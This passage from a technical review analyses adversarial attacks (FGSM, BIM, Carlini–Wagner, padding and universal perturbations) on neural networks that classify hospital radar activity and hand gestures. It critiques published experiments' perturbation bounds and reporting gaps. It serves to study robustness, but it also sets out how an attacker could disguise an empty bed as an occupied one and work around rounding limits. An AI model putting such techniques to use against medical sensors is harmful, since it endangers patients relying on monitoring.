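BIM did more damage than FGSM in every class, as expected, because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found the same pattern across their 85 time-series datasets. By a statistical test, the probability of so consistent a difference arising by chance was less than one in a quadrillion. The Carlini–Wagner attack was the most effective on "turning on bed" but did worse than BIM on "walking in room".

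If an attacker uses the most damaging of the three methods for each class, the average falls to 38.4%, and trying all three on every window could lower it further. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this per-input approach in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, counting an input as safe only if every attack on it fails.

### Why "lying on bed" held at about 69%

The network's accuracy on a person lying in bed was almost the same under all three attacks, between 68.7% and 70.8%. The most likely reason is that the attacks were weaker relative to the signal in these windows. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1.7 counts per reading both for an empty room and for a person in bed, although breathing makes the signal vary about nine times as much as the noise of an empty room.

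The shape of the breathing signal may also make it harder to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that three of the six datasets most resistant to attack were simulated. They suggest that the designers of those datasets made the classes visibly different, so an imperceptible change is not enough to blur them. Breathing is similar because its regular rise and fall is easy to see on a plot, whereas an empty room and a person walking far from the sensor both give small, irregular fluctuations.

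The attacks may instead have failed for technical reasons, which would be less reassuring. If the network's confidence in "lying on bed" is so high that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero. FGSM and BIM then have no direction to follow and leave the window unchanged, even if a harmful perturbation exists. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker in this way. The Carlini–Wagner attack should be less affected, because it uses the scores before the network turns them into confidences. It did no better than BIM, which counts against this explanation, but the team may have given the software only the confidences. According to Nicolae and colleagues, confidences are the toolbox's default input from a network built in Keras, the library that the GE team used.

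Testing larger bounds would have helped to explain the 69% accuracy on "lying on bed". Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the bound until the attack succeeds every time, and plotting accuracy along the way. If accuracy fell steadily at 3, 5 and 10 counts, the small bound would explain the 69%. If it stayed at 69% even for changes large enough to hide the breathing, the attack would be at fault. Yang and colleagues report one bound per class, so 69% is their attacks' result at 1.7 counts, and a better attack could lower accuracy further within the same bound. On a different dataset of radar images, the attack in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

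### What a majority vote would do

A real monitoring system would probably combine many windows, because a new activity report every tenth of a second would be of little use to a nurse. Yang and colleagues combined windows to measure case accuracy without an attack, but they do not give case accuracy under attack.

Voting can make an attack look more or less effective. Suppose that errors are spread evenly across recordings. If the network gets 11% of the windows right in every empty-room recording, the correct class has 107 votes out of 945 and some other class must have at least 280, so the vote is always wrong and accuracy falls to 0%. If the network gets 69% of the windows right in every recording of a person in bed, the correct class always has a clear majority, so accuracy rises to 100%.

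The outcome changes if the errors are bunched together. A recording can be misclassified with as few as 473 wrong windows if they are all assigned to the same class, and it can still be classified correctly with as few as 237 correct windows if the rest are divided evenly among the three other classes. Applying these thresholds to the window accuracies under BIM gives the following limits.

| Class | Correct windows under BIM | Test recordings | Fewest recordings the vote could get right | Most recordings the vote could get right |
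|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 533 of 4,725 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Lying on bed | 3,896 of 5,670 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Turning on bed | 2,645 of 4,725 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Walking in room | 1,498 of 4,725 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8,572 of 19,845 | 21 | 4 | 18 |

Case accuracy under BIM could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 86%. The extremes are unlikely, but errors clustered in the walking class without an attack, and they may also cluster under one. For "lying on bed", the 69% accuracy could mean that the network misclassified about a third of the windows in every recording, or that it misclassified nearly all the windows in two recordings and classified the other four recordings correctly. The volunteers lay on their backs, right sides and left sides, and breathing may move the chest towards the sensor more in some positions than in others. If only some positions were vulnerable, the attack would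 fail on some patients and work nearly all the time on others.

The votes also depend on which wrong classes the windows are assigned to. For walking, an accuracy of 31.7% would give each of the five recordings about 300 correct windows and 645 wrong ones if the errors were spread evenly across recordings. If the wrong ones were split equally among the other three classes, each class would get 215 and "walking" would still win. If most were classified as "no vital signs", as most of the walking errors were without an attack, the vote would fail in all five recordings.

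The team appears to have computed a separate perturbation for each window, but a reading in the middle of a recording belongs to 256 windows. It could therefore be 1.7 counts higher in one window and 1.7 counts lower in the next. An attacker who changes the radar's output before the system cuts it into windows can give each reading only one value, which has to work for every window that contains it. This is harder, so the window accuracies may overstate what such an attacker could achieve. To test this, the team would have had to perturb a whole recording at once and then take the vote.

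### An empty room classified as "lying on bed"

Yang and colleagues give an example of the mistake that worries them most. A small change computed with the Carlini–Wagner attack made the network classify a window of the "no vital signs" class as "lying on bed".

The example shows that the mistake is possible, but not that it is common. BIM made the network misclassify 4,192 of the 4,725 empty-room windows, and the paper does not break these down by predicted class. Many of them could plausibly have become "walking in room". Without an attack, all 130 errors on an empty room went to "walking" and none to "lying", which suggests that "walking" is the easier class to reach, and an untargeted attack will tend to push an input into the easiest wrong class. If most of the 4,192 windows became "walking", the system would also be making a false report, but staff could easily notice the error if they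 knew that the patient couldn't walk.

An empty room is also an imperfect stand-in for a patient whose heart and breathing have stopped. Even if a motionless body gives a similar signal, the signal would change over the course of an emergency. A window covers 25.6 seconds, so it would still contain some breathing for nearly half a minute after the last breath, and once staff reached the bed, their movements would dominate the signal. The test recordings contain no such transitions, and it is not known how the network normally behaves in those minutes or how an attack would affect it.

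The test set covers little of the possible variation even in empty-room recordings. It has five, totalling ten minutes, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 23. When Zhao and colleagues left the room empty for 12 hours, the variance over short stretches sometimes reached 90 to 100. In an occupied room it could be as low as 80, so the two ranges overlapped. The attacked recordings therefore seem to come from a quiet period. Recordings of a noisier empty room might be easier or harder to disguise as those of a sleeping patient.

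The experiment is more informative about whether the room is occupied. An empty-room recording is the right test for detecting patient discharge, the sensor's other purpose. An attack that turns "no vital signs" into "lying on bed" would make an empty bed look occupied, which could delay the next admission or hide that a confused patient had got up and left. For pressure ulcers, the worrying error is classifying a still patient as turning, because the system might then not remind a nurse to move them. This was already the most common error on "lying on bed" without an attack, at 266 windows, but its frequency under attack is unknown.

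### What the paper leaves out

Yang and colleagues give the formulas for their attacks and the bounds, but they omit several details that another team would need to repeat the experiment or judge the figures.

- They do not give BIM's step size or number of steps. The two together limit how far a reading can move. Twenty steps of 0.1 count, for example, could reach the bound of 1.7 counts for a person in bed but would fall far short of the 25.43 counts that the team allowed for turning.
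- They do not say which version of the Carlini–Wagner attack they used. The toolbox has one that minimises Euclidean length and another based on the largest change to any reading. By default, the Euclidean version makes at most ten iterations in each search, compared with the 10,000 that Carlini and Wagner used in their own comparison. Run to the end, an attack with no fixed bound would normally fool an undefended network on almost every window, so an accuracy of 42% suggests that the team either limited the size of the change or stopped early.
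- They do not publish full tables of errors under attack, which would show where the misclassified windows went.
- They report one trained network. Training starts from arbitrary weights, so a second run on the same recordings would produce a different network, and its accuracy under attack might be quite different from 11% or 69%. Swapping the training and test halves would have been another inexpensive check.
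- They do not test random noise of the same size. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries for each input. By the linear argument, noise should do far less harm than a computed change, but an empty room differs from a distant walker only by faint fluctuations, and added noise might blur that difference by itself.

The choice of label could also affect the results. By default, the toolbox pushes an input away from the class the network predicts, which can push a misclassified window towards the correct class. Users can avoid this by supplying the correct class themselves. Before any attack, the network misclassified 12.85% of the walking windows. If the team used the default, the attack may have accidentally corrected some of these windows, which would then count among the 31.7% that were correct under BIM. The formulas in the paper use the class label, so the team may well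 have supplied it.

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice mainly for people who claim that a defence works, and such a claim fails if anyone finds a better attack. Yang and colleagues claim instead that a network is vulnerable, and even a mediocre attack can show this if it succeeds. Better settings could only have lowered accuracy further. The missing noise test and the single trained network are more serious, because they leave unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the computed direction of the changes and how much is specific to this network.

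General Electric may hold some of the missing details. The 2019 paper refers readers to a technical report by the same three people, *Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification in Human Activity Sensing*, for the design of the network. The reference also shows that work on the attacks had begun by then.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. A search for the dataset's identifier finds only the GE team's own paper. Zhao and colleagues put the Doppler recordings online as a download of about 7 megabytes, with the activity in each recording's file name, so another team could train a similar network in an afternoon. But an exact repetition would require knowing which recordings the GE team used for training and which for testing, and neither of its papers lists them.

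Yang and colleagues planned to try black-box attacks and test whether their perturbations transfer to other models. They suspected that perturbations made for neural networks might not fool older classifiers that use hand-picked features, such as the support vector machine the GE team had used in 2015. They also wanted to study defences and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training recordings. No follow-up on these recordings appears to have been published. Later attacks on radar networks used other data, so the accuracy figures for this sensor still come from one network and 21 recordings made in a single room.

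## How large the perturbations are compared with the signal

A change of 1.7 counts is tiny compared with the swings in the signal when a patient turns over, but it is about a third of the signal's normal fluctuation in an empty room. Yang and colleagues chose their bounds on the perturbation from the range of the data (the highest reading minus the lowest) for each class in the test recordings. The table compares each bound with the range and with the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reading from the average.

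| Class | Range (counts) | Standard deviation (counts) | Bound ε (counts) | Bound ÷ range | Bound ÷ standard deviation | Signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 80 | 4.76 | 1.70 | 2.1% | 36% | 9 dB |
| Lying on bed | 564 | 42.57 | 1.70 | 0.30% | 4% | 28 dB |
| Turning on bed | 1,879 | 166.42 | 25.43 | 1.35% | 15% | 16 dB |
| Walking in room | 129 | 12.56 | 4.23 | 3.3% | 34% | 9 dB |

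The last column is in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. If a signal has standard deviation σ and a perturbation moves every reading by ε, the ratio is

20 log₁₀(σ/ε)

At 20 decibels the signal varies ten times as much as the perturbation, and at 0 decibels the two vary equally. The table gives the worst case for an attack that stays within the bound. FGSM produces this worst case if no gradient is zero, while BIM may change some readings by less than the bound allows. The figures may not apply to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which may have had no fixed bound.

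Yang and colleagues write that the bound for turning is less than 1.5% of the signal's range, and conclude that all their perturbations are small. The bound is also below 1.5% for lying on the bed, but it is 2.1% for an empty room and 3.3% for walking. In these last two classes, the perturbations are about a third of the signal's standard deviation.

The classes rank in the same order by accuracy under FGSM and BIM as by signal-to-perturbation ratio. This fits the earlier suggestion that "lying on bed" held up best because its bound was so small, but four classes are too few to prove a connection.

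### Where the bounds may have come from

The bounds are not a fixed share of the range. A bound of 1% of the range in every class would have been 0.8 counts for an empty room, 5.6 for lying, 18.8 for turning and 1.3 for walking. Compared with the actual bounds, this would have let the attacker alter the breathing signal by over three times as much, and the empty-room signal by less than half as much.

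The actual bounds are close to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 times 85 counts. If the four classes have similar averages, 85 counts is roughly the standard deviation of all the test recordings taken together. The team may therefore have divided the readings by their overall standard deviation, a common step before training, and then picked round bounds on the new scale. The paper does not mention this step.

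### Why the range makes a perturbation look small

The range depends only on the highest and lowest readings. If a knock to the sensor had produced a single reading of 1,800 counts in the empty-room recordings, the range would have grown from 80 to 239 counts, and the bound would have dropped from 2.1% of the range to 0.7%, even though the perturbation was the same size. The standard deviation depends on all 6,000 readings in the five recordings, so it would have risen only from about 4.8 to 5.4 counts.

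Something like this probably did widen the ranges. Steady random noise with a standard deviation of 4.76 counts would typically span about 35 counts over 6,000 readings, less than half of the 80 in the table. A perfectly regular breathing wave with a standard deviation of 42.57 counts would span about 120 counts, but the recordings span 564. Real breathing is less regular, but a few large movements or differences between the recordings could easily account for much of the gap. If the range were 120 counts, the bound for lying would be 1.4% of it instead of 0.30%.

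A shifted baseline has a similar effect. If the level around which the readings fluctuate is 40 counts higher in one recording than in another, the range of the class may grow by up to 40 counts, although neither recording is any noisier. The network processes only one window at a time, so it is fairer to compare the perturbation with the variation within a window. Baseline shifts can also inflate the standard deviation if it was calculated from all the recordings pooled together, and the paper does not explain how the team calculated it.

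Dividing the size of a perturbation by the range is still better than dividing it by the reading. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) use the range in *TSFool* because time series often have large values that vary within a narrow range. A change of 1.7 counts is only 0.1% of a Doppler reading of 1,600, but most of that 1,600 is a constant level that contains no information about movement. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) limits each change to a percentage of the reading. On the radar data, a limit of 1% would allow changes of 16 counts, more than three times the standard deviation of readings from an empty room.

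Decibels do not solve this problem by themselves. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses the perturbation-to-signal ratio

10 log₁₀(Pᵥ/Pₓ)

where Pᵥ is the power of the perturbation and Pₓ that of the signal, and power is the average of the squared values. This is the table's ratio upside down, so 9 decibels becomes −9. But if someone forgot to subtract the constant level of about 1,600 counts before calculating the signal's power, the ratio for an empty room would be −59 decibels, and the same perturbation would seem negligible.

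### Comparing the perturbation with noise

Another option is to base the bound on the sensor's noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which concerns devices for controlling particle beams, derives a bound for each channel from the standard deviation of its electronic noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) calls a perturbation nearly imperceptible if its power does not exceed the noise power. In that study, even perturbations well below the noise level considerably reduced the radio classifier's accuracy.

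The radar's noise, estimated roughly from the empty-room recordings, has a standard deviation of 4.76 counts, though air moving in the room may account for some of this. The bound of 1.70 counts is 9 decibels below this level, the 4.23 counts for walking are 1 decibel below it, and the 25.43 counts for turning are 15 decibels above it.

The perturbation for turning is therefore hard to see only because the patient's movements are so large. If the patient lies still between turns, the signal then probably looks more like the "lying on bed" class, and a perturbation of 25.43 counts is 60% of that class's standard deviation. Someone who looked closely at a quiet stretch might well notice it.

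### Maximum change and Euclidean length

The bound limits the maximum change to any one reading, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack usually minimises the Euclidean length. For a perturbation δ of n readings, the two are related by

max|δᵢ| ≤ √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ √n × max|δᵢ|

The upper limit applies when every reading moves by the same amount. With 256 readings and a bound of 1.70 counts, it is

1.70 × √256 = 27.2 counts

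The corresponding lengths are 67.7 counts for walking and 406.9 for turning. A length can't be converted back into the sizes of the individual changes, because a single change of 27.2 counts has the same length as 256 changes of 1.7 counts each.

A perturbation's Euclidean length also grows with the number of readings. Changing each of the 1,200 readings in a full recording by 1.7 counts gives a length of 58.9 counts. The same change to each reading in a shorter recording gives a smaller length, although it looks just as large on a plot. Dividing the squared length by the number of readings, as *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) does, gives the perturbation's power and removes this effect. The power is 2.89, the square of 1.7, for a recording of any duration.

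The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) found that BIM changed radar images more than the Carlini–Wagner attack when measured by Euclidean length, but less when measured by maximum change. BIM spreads small changes over the whole input, while the Carlini–Wagner attack makes larger changes in fewer places. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure perfectly matches what people perceive, and leave the search for a better one to future work.

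### The attacker needs to know the activity

The bound differs between classes, so an attacker has to know what the patient is doing before choosing a bound. This is easy to know in an experiment with labelled recordings. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues avoided the problem by using one bound for all 85 of their datasets and computing the perturbations without the test labels.

In a white-box attack, the attacker could run the network on the unaltered window and choose the bound for the class it predicts. That prediction is right about 92% of the time, and the attacker would choose the wrong bound for some of the remaining windows. The attacker could also set the bound from how much the signal varies, which doesn't require knowing the class.

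A single bound for all classes would probably have given different results. With a bound of 1.70 counts, the perturbation for turning would be only 1% of the standard deviation, and the network would probably classify more of those windows correctly. With a bound of 25.43 counts, the perturbation in an empty room would be over five times as large as the normal fluctuation and would be visible to anyone who plotted the signal. The error that most worries Yang and colleagues, "no vital signs" classified as "lying on bed", is less affected because the two classes have the same bound. An attacker who wanted only that error could use 1.70 counts throughout.

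### Rounding to whole counts

An attacker who has to supply whole counts can use only one count, because two would exceed the bound of 1.70. This 41% reduction lowers the shift in the score in the earlier linear example from 4.35 to 2.56.

Rounding has little effect on the larger bounds. It reduces the permitted change by 5% for walking (from 4.23 to 4 counts) and by 2% for turning (from 25.43 to 25). The attacks did the most damage in an empty room, where the bound is only 1.70 counts, so that result is one of the most sensitive to rounding.

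*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding adversarial images to whole pixel values made 14 of 20 published attack programs less successful. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10%, because it looks for the smallest change that works and rounding can easily undo it. BIM's success rate did not fall, because it moved each pixel by whole steps. FGSM's fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%, but it had moved pixels by about 76 levels out of 255, so rounding by half a level made little difference. The FGSM result is therefore weak evidence of how rounding would affect perturbations bounded at 1.7 counts.

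An attacker can often repair the damage that rounding does to a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner did this by adjusting one pixel at a time after rounding, which never failed in their tests. They note that rounding matters more for their attack than for earlier ones because their perturbations are smaller. Yang and colleagues do not mention rounding, so they probably passed fractional readings to the network.

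Whether an attacker has to round the perturbation to whole counts depends on where they change the signal. A program that receives the readings after conversion may accept fractions. If the attacker changes the voltage before conversion, the converter rounds the signal and the perturbation together. Because the signal's noise covers several counts, adding 0.4 counts would push about 40% of the readings up to the next whole number, so the average change would still be about 0.4. Rounding hinders the attacker most when they have to replace one whole number with another.

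### What plots and standard deviations can show

Yang and colleagues call their perturbations small for two other reasons. The plotted curves show no obvious difference before and after an attack, and their standard deviations are similar. In an empty room, for example, the standard deviation is 4.76 counts before an attack, 4.85 after FGSM and 4.71 after the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Similar standard deviations are weak evidence. If a perturbation moves each reading by ε and is unrelated to the signal, the new standard deviation is

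√(σ² + ε²)

For an empty room, the standard deviation of the perturbed signal is √(4.76² + 1.70²) = 5.05 counts. This is only 6% higher than without the perturbation, although the perturbation is 36% as large as the signal's variation. A recording played backwards would have exactly the same standard deviation as the original, even if the two curves looked very different.

How visible a change is on a plot depends on the plot's scale. On a plot five centimetres high that just fits the readings for turning, a change of 25.43 counts is 0.7 millimetres high. On a plot of the same height that just fits the readings for an empty room, a change of 1.70 counts is 1.1 millimetres high. Yang and colleagues show examples but report no test of whether people could tell the curves apart. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) describes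 radio spectrograms that were barely distinguishable before and after an attack, and concludes that an objective measure is needed to judge the distortion.

Wang and colleagues argue that people notice changes to a time series more easily than changes to a photograph. In their example, a large change to one pixel is hard to find, but an equally large change to one reading in a heart recording produces an obvious spike. They propose a measure called the camouflage coefficient:

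C = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here x′ is the altered series, mᵢ is the average of all the series in its true class, and dᵢ is their average distance from mᵢ. mⱼ and dⱼ are the same quantities for the wrong class that the network chose. If C is below 1, the altered series is still relatively closer to its true class. The measure was also tested in studies with 65 volunteers.

The coefficient would work poorly on sliding radar windows. One window may start as the patient breathes in and the next as the patient breathes out, so the average of many breathing windows is almost flat, much like the average of windows from an empty room. A better measure would have to line up the breaths or compare something other than the raw readings, such as their frequencies.

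It may not matter much in a hospital whether a person could see the perturbation, because staff want to know whether a patient has moved and have little reason to look at the raw voltage readings. They might also miss a much larger perturbation, while an automatic check could catch one that is invisible on a plot. The size of the perturbation is better evidence of how fragile the network is than of whether anyone on the ward would notice an attack.

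### Comparing radar studies

The size of a perturbation bound can only be judged against the scale of the data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used a bound of 0.1. *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (2019) used datasets from the same archive and found that their values spanned about six units, which would make 0.1 about 1.7% of the range. On images scaled from 0 to 1, the same bound would be 10% of the range. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* also uses a bound of 0.1 but does not state the scale of its spectrograms, so readers can't work out what percentage of the range it represents.

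A shared scale would not be enough to rank the studies, because their input sizes, networks and activities also differ. A 128 by 128 spectrogram has 64 times as many values as a GE window, and by the linear argument, an attacker who can change more values needs to change each one less. Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing results directly between models, even when both use pixels on the same scale.

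To allow comparison, a radar study would need to report the scale of its inputs after any rescaling, the number of values in each input, and the signal's standard deviation within a window. It would also need to report the maximum change and the perturbation's power, both measured on the finished adversarial examples, because an attack may change the input by less than its bound allows. Ozbulak and colleagues come close to this by scaling their inputs from 0 to 1 and reporting the median and spread of both the maximum change and the perturbation's Euclidean length.

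The most useful result would be a graph of accuracy against the signal-to-perturbation ratio, with a line for each class. Radio researchers already choose the ratio first and calculate ε from it, as in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019). At 20 decibels, ε for the GE recordings would be 0.48 counts for an empty room, 4.26 for lying, 16.6 for turning and 1.26 for walking. Because the empty-room value is below one count, an attacker restricted to whole counts could not change any reading there.

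## Experiments on radar images

The GE experiment tested one sensor, one small network and an attacker who knew its weights. The few experiments on radar images cover other sensors, larger networks and attackers who know less. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, credits Yang and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on Doppler-based activity recognition, and finds that researchers then turned mostly to systems that sense movement with Wi-Fi signals.

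### Hand gestures in range–Doppler frames

Ozbulak and colleagues attacked networks that recognise hand gestures for controlling a smart home. Nine people stood in front of a low-power radar and made six gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left, swiping right, thumb up and thumb down. The 2,347 recordings average 2.16 seconds in length. Each recording becomes a sequence of 50 range–Doppler frames, each 80 by 126 points, and the network classifies the whole sequence at once.

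A sequence holds 504,000 values, while a GE window holds 256. By the linear argument, a computed change could have up to 710 times (the square root of 504,000) the effect of random noise, compared with 16 times for the GE network. The real factor is probably much lower, because much of each frame is likely to be background.

The team attacked three kinds of network:

- A 3D-CNN has filters that slide across the height and width of the frames and also through time. With about 647,000 weights, it is small enough for cheap household hardware.
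- ResNeXt is a deeper design with 8.1 million weights. It has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.
- A CNN-LSTM first applies a CNN to each frame separately. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which passes information from one frame to the next, then combines the results. It has about 17.8 million weights.

Ozbulak and colleagues trained one copy of each network on recordings of four people and another on recordings of the other five, and tested each copy on people who were not in its training data. The 3D-CNN classified 74% of the test gestures correctly, ResNeXt 72% and the CNN-LSTM 67%, compared with 17% for guessing. The GE network's 92% accuracy came from an easier test, since the same volunteers could appear in both its training and test recordings.

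### Success when the attacker has the network

All the Ghent attacks were targeted, so each succeeded only if the network chose the gesture the attacker wanted. The team also imposed three restrictions that the GE experiment lacked. Every altered value had to stay between 0.31 and 0.83, the lowest and highest values in the data. The attacker had to round each value to one of the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image, and had one second to compute each perturbation. In that time, one graphics card could run about 200 steps of BIM or 72 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the 3D-CNN.

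The table gives the success rates over 1,000 attempts. "Architecture" means the type and arrangement of a network's layers, without the weights. The last column is for an attack, described later, on the padding at the end of a recording.

| What the attacker has | Perturbation computed on | Network attacked | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | Padding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 3D-CNN | The same 3D-CNN | 100% | 97% | 84% |
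| The network itself | ResNeXt | The same ResNeXt | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| The network itself | CNN-LSTM | The same CNN-LSTM | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| The architecture, and recordings of other people | 3D-CNN | Another 3D-CNN | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| The architecture, and recordings of other people | ResNeXt | Another ResNeXt | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| The architecture, and recordings of other people | CNN-LSTM | Another CNN-LSTM | 13% | 11% | 73% |
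| The training recordings, but not the architecture | 3D-CNN | ResNeXt | 35% | 30% | 48% |
| The training recordings, but not the architecture | ResNeXt | 3D-CNN | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Only similar recordings and a similar network | 3D-CNN | ResNeXt | 30% | 21% | 41% |
| Only similar recordings and a similar network | ResNeXt | 3D-CNN | 19% | 18% | 25% |

With full knowledge of the network, BIM always succeeded, and its perturbations were tiny. Their median Euclidean length on the 3D-CNN was 0.79. Spread evenly over the sequence, this is

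0.79 / √504,000 = 0.0011

per value, or 0.2% of the range from 0.31 to 0.83. The largest change to any value was typically about one grey level. ResNeXt needed even less, with a median length of 0.19.

Yang and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and counted how many windows of the Doppler time series the attack caused the network to misclassify, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues fixed the computing time and measured the size of the perturbations that succeeded on radar images. Because of this difference, BIM's 100% success rate on radar images does not show that they are easier to attack than Doppler time series, where BIM left 42% of the windows correctly classified.

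The Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly worse than BIM, although researchers usually consider it the stronger method. The team attributes most of this to the time limit, because Carlini–Wagner's search for a small perturbation takes longer. Withstanding a time-limited Carlini–Wagner attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

### Attackers who do not have the network

The success rate fell to between 18% and 30% when the attacker had no access to the target network or its training data and used perturbations made for the 3D-CNN against ResNeXt, or the reverse. Perturbations made for these two networks had similar success rates against the CNN-LSTM, between 19% and 26%, so adding an LSTM layer did not protect against the attacks.

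Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes that the perturbation did not cause. The networks misclassified 26% to 33% of unaltered test gestures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the five wrong gestures, each wrong gesture would receive 5% to 7% of the recordings without an attack. A success rate of 18% is well above that, but a control run with unaltered recordings would have shown how much of it, if any, came from ordinary mistakes.

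For the 3D-CNN, knowing the architecture helped the attacker much more than having the training data. BIM succeeded 79% of the time against another 3D-CNN trained on different people, but only 35% of the time against a ResNeXt trained on the same people. For ResNeXt the difference was small (35% and 28%). An outsider could train a substitute for the GE sensor's network, because the sensor's recordings are public and the GE papers describe the network's general design. A manufacturer that trained a different network on private recordings would give an attacker much less information.

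Because of the one-second limit, the black-box success rates are probably lower than an attacker with more time or faster hardware would achieve. ResNeXt takes up to seven times as long as the 3D-CNN to classify a recording, so an attacker who uses it gets fewer steps per second. Ozbulak and colleagues also blame the limit for the 13% success rate between two copies of the CNN-LSTM, their largest network. On the same pair, the padding attack, which an attacker can prepare in advance, succeeded 73% of the time. But its perturbations were about twelve times as long, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference.

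The figures could also be too high if the black-box attacks stopped as soon as the attacked network's answer changed. The team does not explain when these attacks stopped, but describes the reported lengths as an indication of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. To stop at that point, an attacker would have to check the answer after each step. Someone without access to the hospital's system could not do this and would have to choose a stopping point in advance.

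Successful perturbations from the 3D-CNN were also larger than those from ResNeXt. Under BIM, their median length rose from 0.79 against the same network to 2.27 against another 3D-CNN and 3.12 against a ResNeXt trained on other people. The medians for perturbations from ResNeXt stayed between 0.19 and 0.24. The team attributes this difference to skip connections, citing earlier work on images. The medians include only successful attacks, so the perturbation size needed in the failed cases is unknown.

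### Changing only the frames where nothing happens

Because gestures rarely last exactly 50 frames, Ozbulak and colleagues cut longer recordings to their middle 50 frames and padded shorter ones with copies of a median frame, calculated from the whole dataset so that it would not favour any gesture. If 50 frames correspond to the average duration of 2.16 seconds, a typical 1.6-second swipe to the left fills about 37 frames, and the remaining 13 are padding.

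The padding attack alters only these added frames. It starts with ordinary padding M and repeats

M′ = M + α K ⊙ ∇g

where g is the network's score for the gesture the attacker wants, ∇g lists how fast that score rises with each value, and α sets the step size. K is 1 in the three padding frames that the attack has changed least so far and 0 in all the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists value by value. Each step therefore changes three frames, and the next step moves on to others. When the team left out K, the changes piled up in a few frames and the attack became unreliable.

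When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on the 3D-CNN and 74% on ResNeXt. It could not reach 100% because many recordings of drumming and shaking, the longest gestures, have little or no padding to alter. The attack did better than BIM in most black-box cases, but with larger perturbations.

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that even these are hard to see because they are spread over many frames. As an example, they divide a length of 3.45 by 30 frames and get 0.115 per frame. But Euclidean lengths do not divide in this way, since it is the squares that add up. The correct figure is

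3.45 / √30 = 0.63

or more than five times as much. The perturbations may be hard to see all the same. In the sequence of altered padding that the team prints, a perturbation of length 4.75 covers 15 frames, which works out at about three grey levels per value.

This attack does not apply to GE windows, which have no padding because they slide along a continuous recording. It could apply to a hospital system that cuts out single events, such as a patient's turns in bed, and pads each one to a standard length. The designer could prevent the attack by adding the padding inside the classifier, after the last point at which anyone can alter the data, or by having the network ignore the padding.

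### Perturbations prepared in advance

A universal perturbation is a single precomputed pattern that works on many inputs, so an attacker does not need to compute a new one for each recording. The padding attack uses this idea, and Ozbulak and colleagues write that an attacker can compute the padding once and use it repeatedly. However, their success rates come from 1,000 optimisations, and they do not separately report how often padding computed for one gesture works on another.

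In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested universal perturbations on two networks that recognise fitness exercises from millimetre-wave radar. One network took voxels (small cubes into which the system divides the space in front of the radar) as input, and the other took heatmaps. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The team also tested black-box attacks and dealt with the rounding of altered values.

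Ozbulak and colleagues state that they evaluated only targeted attacks, and their formulas push the network towards a chosen class. Xie and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken in describing these earlier Ghent attacks as untargeted.

A universal perturbation would suit an attacker on a hospital ward, where the signal arrives continuously and the attacker can't predict when the patient will next move. On the GE data it would also have to work at every starting point, because the same breath appears at a different position in each window. Nobody appears to have tried this on Doppler time series.

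### Which frames the attack changes

The Carlini–Wagner attack changed some frames of the Ghent recordings much more than others, and it changed the padding at the end the least. Ozbulak and colleagues suspected that the attack concentrated on the frames the network relied on most.

To test this, they replaced each of a recording's 50 frames, one at a time, with the median frame and measured how much the network's score for the correct gesture changed. The frames whose replacement affected the score most were also the ones that the attack had changed most. Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an input that contributed to a network's answer, highlighted much the same frames. The team calls the relationship strong, but shows it in graphs of medians and does not give a correlation coefficient. The graphs also cover only perturbations that transferred from one 3D-CNN to another.

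This is expected of an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. Protecting the important frames would not necessarily be enough, because the padding attack changes the network's classification without altering the gesture. Its perturbations are larger, though, with a median length of 3.34 on the 3D-CNN and 3.07 on ResNeXt, compared with 0.50 and 0.17 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

An engineer working on a monitoring system could use a heatmap like this to check whether the network recognises "lying on bed" from the breathing wave or from something incidental, such as a faint ripple from the ventilation. The heatmap would be less useful for detecting attacks, because a perturbation affects the same frames that the network would have used anyway.

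### Recognising people by their walk

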